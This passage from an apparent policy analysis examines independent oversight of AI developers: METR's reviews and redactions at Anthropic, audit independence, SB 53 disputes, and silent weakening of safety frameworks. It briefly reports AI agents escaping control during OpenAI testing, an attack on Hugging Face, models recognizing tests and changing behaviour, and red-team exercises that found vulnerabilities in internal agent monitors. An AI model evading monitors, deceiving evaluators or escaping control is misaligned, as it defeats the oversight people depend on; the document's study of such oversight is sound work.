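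*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR may publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic controls much of the evidence. The first assessment under the new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

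METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company would also want to keep such details from its competitors for commercial reasons.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have weighed it differently, but no outside expert can now check METR's reading. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its independence in other respects more important.

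Redaction was much less of a problem in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem. The companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

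Perhaps deeper access leads to more redaction, because reviewers see more that the company wants to keep secret. The reports also covered different subjects. The earlier one was about AI agents misbehaving inside companies, and the speed of a company's research is probably a more sensitive topic.

METR can also put some pressure on a company to justify its redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full version and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for them.

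The table compares these arrangements with the audits in Gujarat.

| | Old Gujarat audits | New Gujarat audits | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR raises its own money; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | OpenAI |
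| Who can end the arrangement | The plant | Not the plant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the reviewer sees | The plant, on three visits a year | The same | Much of what an employee sees | Test results and safeguards |
| Who controls the report | The auditor sends it to the plant and the regulator | The same | METR writes the conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | OpenAI |

METR's position is strongest on access and payment. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably risk displeasing a developer. It is weaker on selection and dismissal than on anything else, because although the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve reviewers helps, the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

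In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

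Gyges is right that a bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR reviews by invitation and cannot stop a release. But a reviewer without authority can still be useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an outside review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, together with an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. The review seems to have changed what Anthropic told the public about its reasoning. The model was already on sale, so this is not evidence that METR could have changed the decision to release it.

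### The auditors that companies must now hire

The companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so there will be more outside reviewers. If each company chooses, pays and can replace its own auditor, that auditor will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat's old system, where being external was not enough to make auditors honest.

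The government could adopt parts of the experiment's design without much difficulty. It could approve a pool of auditors and assign one to each company, and the companies could pay into a common fund at a rate that covers the work. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might give a company an auditor who knows little about its kind of model, so it might be better to choose at random from two or three suitable candidates.

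Experience with online platforms suggests that the firms hired to do independent audits can also weaken them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms, and Britain's Online Safety Act also provides for outside scrutiny. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) reviewed both laws and the growing audit industry in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. They warn that traditional audit firms may reduce an ambitious investigation to a standard routine, or weaken it through subcontracting, tight deadlines and their many other lines of business.

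That last concern could apply to any large consulting company that evaluates an AI developer. A firm that hopes to sell the developer other services, or to sell its own clients services based on the developer's models, has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Terzis and colleagues wrote when these laws were new, so they based their forecast on how the industry works rather than on audit results.

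### Do outsiders know enough to judge?

A developer could object that strict independence would exclude the people who understand its models. Many of the best-qualified reviewers have worked at an AI company, have friends at one or may want a job at one. If a government barred all of them, it could end up with auditors who are free of conflicts of interest but don't know what to look for.

Oversight assumes that overseers can evaluate what they oversee. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this becomes less true as AI systems become more capable. If a company is hiding a test result, an order to disclose it solves the problem, but even a reviewer with every file may reach the wrong conclusion if the model recognized the test and changed its behavior.

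Rost's evidence, a comparison of six ways of governing AI, cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from capable models and how much from weak institutions. More importantly, a model that deceives outside evaluators can also deceive the company's staff. This is a reason to doubt every safety test, but it does little to show that only insiders should do the testing.

The choice between knowledge and independence is easier to see as a calculation. If we ignore false alarms, the chance that a review produces an adverse finding about a dangerous model is:

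*P(adverse finding) = P(reviewer notices the danger) × P(reviewer reports it, having noticed)*

Suppose an inside expert would notice 80% of dangerous models but report only half of those because of pressure from colleagues. The review would catch 40% of dangerous models. An outsider who noticed only 50% but reported 90% of those would catch slightly more, 45%. An expert with good access whom the company could not dismiss might notice 80% and report 90% of those, catching 72%.

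These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to consider the parts of independence separately. A rule about who pays and dismisses the reviewer excludes little expertise, while a rule against ever having worked at an AI company could exclude a lot. In Gujarat, the auditors were already qualified, and the same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

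Outsiders have also found things that insiders missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also took three weeks. These results make it hard to argue that outsiders know too little to help. But both were narrow security exercises with a clear test of success, so they don't prove that outsiders can judge whether a model is safe to release.

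Much of what outsiders lack is access, which a company can provide. After the Hugging Face incident, METR said independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, reconstruct what happened from complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. If a company gives a reviewer only three days and a summary, the review may well be shallow.

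Giving reviewers access creates a security risk, because every outside organization that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Letting reviewers work on the developer's equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

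Backchecks could guard against that dependence fairly cheaply. A second group, which the developer had not chosen, could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. A rerun would show whether the first group had reported its scores accurately, though not whether the model was too dangerous to release. The first group would also know in advance that someone might check its results.

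## Do outside visibility and penalties make procedures bind?

A reviewer like METR can report that a developer ignored its own rules, but it can't fine the developer. Other industries have also written their own safety rules and relied mostly on public opinion and peer pressure to enforce them. A leading example is Responsible Care, a program the American chemical industry started in 1989.

### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

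Chemical companies had a bad reputation in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones too.

The industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't require specific results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in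 the program's first decade it never did.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of a voluntary program cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987, whether or not they are in such a program. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the program in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

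King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Big plants and some kinds of production naturally pollute more, so they compared each plant with others like it:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that line of business*

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster. In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than other companies. That difference was no longer statistically clear when they compared each company with itself over time, but this second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore safer to conclude that the program did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

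The companies that joined were also dirtier than average for their line of business. King and Lenox suspected that some joined to shield themselves from blame. If every member can point to the same codes, outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, and a company that has an accident can argue that it was following accepted practice. But dirty companies may have joined because they had the most to learn from the program, or members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

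The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more, by drawing attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the program's benefit. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

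Public pressure was easier to apply because anyone could look up what a plant had released. AI developers have no equivalent of this emissions register. A researcher repeating the study on AI safety frameworks could find out which companies had adopted one, but would have no yearly measure of how dangerous each company's models were.

### Adding outside checks

The chemical industry later tightened its program. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to a defender of the program quoted in The Duke Chronicle. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in reforming the program. He adds that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance.

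King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before the program had outside checks, so they don't show whether certification made members pollute less. Even if a certifier confirms that a company has a management system, the company may follow its procedures without improving its results, as Bromley and Powell predicted.

The best argument for outside enforcement in King and Lenox's paper is a comparison with nuclear power. American nuclear companies set up an association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical association, it was backed by a government regulator. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

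King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the answer. They offered this as a hypothesis because nuclear power differed from the chemical industry in other ways too. It had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies do.

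### Inspections help, and threats may not

Penalties and inspections usually come from the same regulator, so it is hard to know which of them matters. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) separated the two using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. They examined which plants kept their promises to police themselves.

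Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. This fits evidence from employment, where a government compliance review had a larger effect than the contract that required an affirmative action plan. Watching competitors may matter because a company that spends money on compliance doesn't want to lose business to one that skips it.

Plants were also more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a manager who volunteers may believe in the commitment, while one who signs under threat may mainly want to end the threat and has less reason to continue once it is gone.

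Separately, plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. Self-policing therefore worked worst at the plants that most needed it, and Short and Toffel concluded that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Regulators don't threaten companies at random, so part of the apparent effect of threats may come from the kind of company that gets threatened. An inspector may notice warning signs, such as an evasive manager, that never appear in a plant's record. The finding about inspections has a similar weakness, but regulators tend to inspect troublesome plants more, which would make inspections look less useful than they are.

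This is compatible with King's view that effective programs need the threat of government regulation, because the two kinds of threat are different. Companies have a reason to make their program work if a regulator might step in when the whole industry fails, but a single company told to sign or face a penalty may do no more than sign.

This suggests that an AI company's voluntary framework might bind it more than one required by law, unless someone inspects the company afterwards. California's SB 53 relies mainly on published documents, incident reports and the prospect of a fine. It is therefore stronger on penalties than on inspections, which Short and Toffel found more effective.

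### How employers avoided New York's hiring law in plain sight

New York City tried a law based on disclosure before California did. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, must post the results online, and must tell applicants that the software is being used. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

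For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for these documents in late 2023. The students searched as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the researchers checked the results.

| | All employers | Employers with open jobs in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Employers searched | 391 | 267 |
| Bias audits found | 18 | 14 |
| Notices to applicants found | 13 | 12 |

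Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The researchers could not conclude from this that nearly all employers were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city defined this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One ranks applicants by its score, while the other says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant can't tell which employer is which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

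Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't show a violation either. An employer that has posted no audit online might not use the software the law covers, might never have heard of the law, or might have hidden a bad audit.

Some employers appear to have withheld audits with unfavorable results. Auditors measure bias with an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then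 declined to post it.

The penalties help explain why. By the researchers' estimate, an employer that posted nothing risked at most $547,500 a year in city fines. The city did not punish employers for a bad ratio, but publishing one gave federal officials and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with bad results not to publish them. The published audits would then look good even if the typical tool was biased.

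The city also relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants seldom knew enough to complain. The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department in charge.

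The department had also examined the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The documents were public, so the difference came from how well each group checked them. The department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

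These reviews don't show whether the law reduced bias in hiring. But companies have little reason to prepare disclosures carefully if the regulator doesn't read them closely, and AI safety reports are much harder to check than a table of hiring rates.

### The first disputes under SB 53

SB 53 avoids the worst of New York's problem because an AI developer can't easily claim that the law doesn't apply to it. The duty to publish a framework covers developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and there are so few of them that a missing framework would be easy to notice. But each developer still interprets its own framework, and the first dispute under the law was about interpretation.

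In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog read OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as requiring extra safeguards for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous." This was null compliance on a smaller scale, because outsiders knew that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards but could not establish that its rules required them.

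The next allegation was easier to check. OpenAI's second published framework, from May 2026, commits the company to assess each new model in four areas: cyber offense, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI must assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each area, and each tier calls for different safeguards.

OpenAI has since released three major models: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September. In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of them, and alleged that it had therefore broken the law at least three times, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

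OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and described the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements. It had assessed all these models under the older *Preparedness Framework* and published the results.

That answer is fairly good for cybersecurity, where OpenAI gave Astra its most severe rating and told the public. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of that risk. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or did it without publishing the tier. It is established that the tiers are missing, but so far only alleged that this breaks the law.

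California has since taken action against OpenAI, but mainly over a different matter, the Hugging Face incident. The state began a formal investigation in August 2026. At the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

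The state sued in November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies, but does not mention the missing tiers. These are also allegations, and neither the subpoena nor the lawsuit is a finding that OpenAI violated SB 53.

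The lawsuit could still affect OpenAI's procedures more than a fine for missing tiers would. The state is seeking a court order as well as money, and the case is about how OpenAI contains and monitors models during testing. Courts have long enforced general laws against deception and nuisance, so the state does not have to depend on a new, untested statute.

### What a subpoena did not reveal

In its complaint, the state also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state learned little more from its subpoenas than a journalist could have learned without them.

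The Hugging Face incident became known partly because it had a victim outside the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. When an incident stays within a developer's own systems, no outside victim can alert the developer. SB 53 usually gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Fortune (2026). But a company can report an incident only after noticing it and deciding that it qualifies.

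In ordinary times, outsiders see even less of what they would need to judge a safety procedure.

| Question | What outsiders can usually see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do the tests? | A published report and its date | Tests that staff dropped or repeated until the model passed |
| Did the tests find a problem? | The results the company chose to publish | Adverse findings that it disputed or ignored |
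| Did anyone object? | A resignation or a leak | Objections that managers overruled |
| Did the rules change? | The text of the framework, including unannounced revisions if someone saved the old version | The reasons for the change |

The right-hand column contains most of the evidence needed to tell whether a procedure affects decisions. A watchdog can count the risk tiers in a published document, but not the times an executive told a safety team to drop an objection.

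### Fines push effort towards what people can see

A company that wants to avoid a penalty has reason to consider both its size and the chance that anyone will discover the breach:

*expected penalty = chance of discovery × fine*

In a hypothetical example, a developer has two problems, each of which would cost $300,000 to fix. It has left a required rating out of its safety report, and one of its tests is too weak to detect a dangerous ability. Each breach carries a $1 million fine. Outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing the missing rating but only a 2% chance of discovering the weak test.

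| | Expected penalty for the missing rating | Expected penalty for the weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $900,000 | $20,000 |
| Fine of $10 million | $9 million | $200,000 |
| Fine of $1 million, with inspectors who have a 40% chance of finding the weak test | $900,000 | $400,000 |

If the fine were $1 million, a developer that cared only about money would add the rating and keep the weak test. A $10 million fine would not change that, but competent inspectors would.

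Work on the rating could also take testers away from improving the tests. The fine would then make the model slightly more dangerous, even though the company complied more.

A developer may also decide that it is easiest to remove the promise. SB 53 allows revisions, so OpenAI could in principle drop its risk tiers. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune.

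Enforcing the visible part of a procedure still has some value. To publish an honest loss-of-control tier, OpenAI would have to assess that risk, and a high tier would commit it to particular safeguards. A requirement works better when the visible item is hard to produce without doing the hidden work. A risk tier with supporting evidence is harder to produce without that work than a statement that the company has considered the risk.

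The size of the fine matters more for decisions about whether to release a model. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 requires to publish a framework. Delaying an important model by a few weeks could easily cost more, so the fine alone would rarely persuade a company to wait, though bad publicity or a court order might.

New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish every adverse finding would give developers another reason to avoid tests that might reveal problems. A regulator could reduce this problem by having companies report their findings, and what they did about each one, confidentially, and by penalizing them more for hiding a finding than for having one. It would also need staff who could tell when a company had reported too few findings.

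## How well do AI developers keep to their published procedures?

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework, but few outsiders see the decisions the company makes under it. Most research on whether developers keep to their procedures has therefore examined these documents, and there is much less evidence about what developers did after an adverse finding.

A developer can stay in compliance by rewriting its framework, and an auditor who compared the company's conduct only with the current version would miss the change.

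### How the promises change between versions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers rewrite their commitments without telling readers. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

A commitment here is any statement of what the developer will do, intends to do or may do. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted the changes into three groups:

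- Announced changes, where a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
- Partially announced changes, where the account mentions the commitment or its general topic but not the direction or substance of the change.
- Silent changes, which the account does not identify even by topic.

Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, but the 2026 version requires one at least every twelve months. In the changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but doesn't say that the discussions can now be half as frequent.

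The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer's account does not identify. It has a strict form and a lenient one:

*strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ material changes*

*lenient rate = silent changes ÷ material changes*

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account; the other four were all from xAI, which published none. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was therefore 30%, and the strict rate, which also counts the partially announced ones, was 64%.

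| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
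| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Developers left some important changes out of their own summaries of revisions. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause when its safety measures fell behind with a commitment to "act promptly" to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision. A narrower commitment to pause training remained until 2026. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and its twelve-item changelog doesn't mention the change.

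Developers sometimes say plainly when they weaken their procedures. Meta's old framework called for withholding a model that reached the "high" risk threshold. The new one allows release with sufficient safeguards, and Meta states this change directly in its changelog.

Across all twelve pairs, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and 230 of them (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That percentage excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those count as strengthenings, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. A count can't show whether a new duty to publish reports makes up for a lost commitment to pause, so the 75% is better evidence that developers weaken existing commitments than that their frameworks became weaker overall.

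### Quieter about weakening than about strengthening

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. They missed a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs.

Zhu gives separate explanations for why changelogs are vague and why they obscure weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. The vagueness fits Vaughan's structural secrecy, in which a division of work keeps information from people who need it. The people who write a changelog think of the revision in terms of its themes, and may not notice every commitment that changed under each theme. But that would hide strengthenings as often as weakenings. Meyer and Rowan's theory and Brunsson's can explain the difference, because an organization that keeps up a formal structure for other people's benefit has reason to advertise what it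 adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu therefore interprets the difference as decoupling, but does not claim that anyone intended it, since the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

This is decoupling only in a stretched sense, because the comparison is between two formal documents, the framework and the changelog, and not between a document and what developers do. The evidence is also weaker than it appears from the headline figures. If mentioning the general topic counts as disclosing a change, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings undisclosed. Developers therefore mentioned the topic about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to reveal the direction of the change when a commitment had become weaker.

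That may still be a form of concealment, since a developer can describe relaxing a rule as "adjusting" it. But the coding rules may have contributed. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which happened in 54 cases. A developer that announced only the strengthening might then have appeared to be hiding a weakening.

### How reliable are the counts?

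Anthropic's Claude models coded all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and later re-examined 249 that were coded differently in further model runs. No other person coded the data independently, and Zhu had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's framework might bias the results, though Zhu has released the data so that others can check it.

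The models were consistent about whether a change was material and which way it went, but less consistent about whether the developer had announced it. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on that last question was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is a common minimum for tentative conclusions. The re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The rates, especially the lenient one, could change again if people coded the same documents.

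The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a revision changes three commitments in one section and the changelog mentions only one, two of the three changes are silent, but the section as a whole is not. Counting by section gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Readers who rely on the developers' own accounts would miss many of the changes by either method, but "two-thirds" is too precise a summary.

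A redline, which marks every deletion and insertion, would remove most of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu checked one of the smaller revisions and found that its redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts did not identify two of them. California's SB 53 requires developers to give a justification when they change their frameworks, but a developer can explain why it revised a document without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that the law also require a list of changes.

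A framework's text can also change while its version number stays the same. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an edited file under the same number. The edited version no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones without surpassing them.

None of this shows what the companies did, because a developer might delete a promise and still do what it promised, or leave the promise in place and ignore it.

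### What the current texts commit companies to

Developers can easily keep vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

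Those scores may mostly reflect how young the field is. Comparing the developers with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks them. The median score was 20%, while a company that adopted the best of its peers' practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a post in detail. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while measuring the risk of a new AI system may require methods that are not yet fully developed. So developers have less excuse for lacking risk officers and auditors than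 for lacking risk estimates.

These scores rate what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company would score well for promising an audit even if it skipped it, and would score zero for a good audit team that its framework never mentions. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, when several developers published fuller frameworks.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance analysis, a method for studying what an object makes easy or hard for people to do. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by strength, from those that only allow an action, through those that encourage or request it, to those that demand it.

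One analysis concluded that OpenAI's framework demands nothing. The framework requests tests in a few areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but these leave out most of the 24 categories in a standard list of AI risks. The Safety Advisory Group lacks the final say and also depends on OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, controls the resources for the work, and can make a decision without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster."

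This makes the advisory group weaker than a typical second line of defense at a bank. In the employment studies, a diversity manager could at least ask for reasons before a decision. OpenAI's leadership may normally wait for the group's advice, but the text does not require it to.

The claim that the framework demands nothing is less useful, because it follows partly from how Coggins and colleagues define a demand. They point out that the framework is only a PDF file and that people can always work around a request, but by that standard almost no company policy demands anything. They also say that OpenAI's chief executive co-leads the board committee that oversees his decisions. This appears to be out of date, since he had left the committee by September 2024.

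The analysis shows what the framework allows OpenAI's leaders to do, but it can't show how often they have done it. For example, a chief executive who can overrule a committee might do so every month or never.

### The study behind the July 2026 news reports

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed. NPR Illinois carried WBUR's story on the study, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), in July 2026.

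News outlets reported the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. This agrees with Zhu's count, but the two are not fully independent because both draw on the same published frameworks.

The reviewers' remarks about authority are more relevant to whether procedures constrain decisions. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. They advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

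The overall grades poorly measure whether companies follow their procedures, because they also cover matters such as watermarking, user privacy and military contracts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a framework.

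### What companies did with outsiders' findings

Casper, Singh and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center that examines what companies did after outside evaluators reported a danger. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse and concerned an identifiable model or developer.

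Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access.

The study is better evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm a company's response than that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. A developer may fix a weakness without announcing it, to avoid drawing attackers' attention, or may have found the same problem itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings that had no confirmed response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%.

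The findings also came from outside the companies. A framework may specify what happens when a developer's own test crosses a threshold but not what happens when a university laboratory reports a problem. Developers could therefore have this record even if they follow their internal procedures fairly well.

### Did the framework cause OpenAI's August pause?

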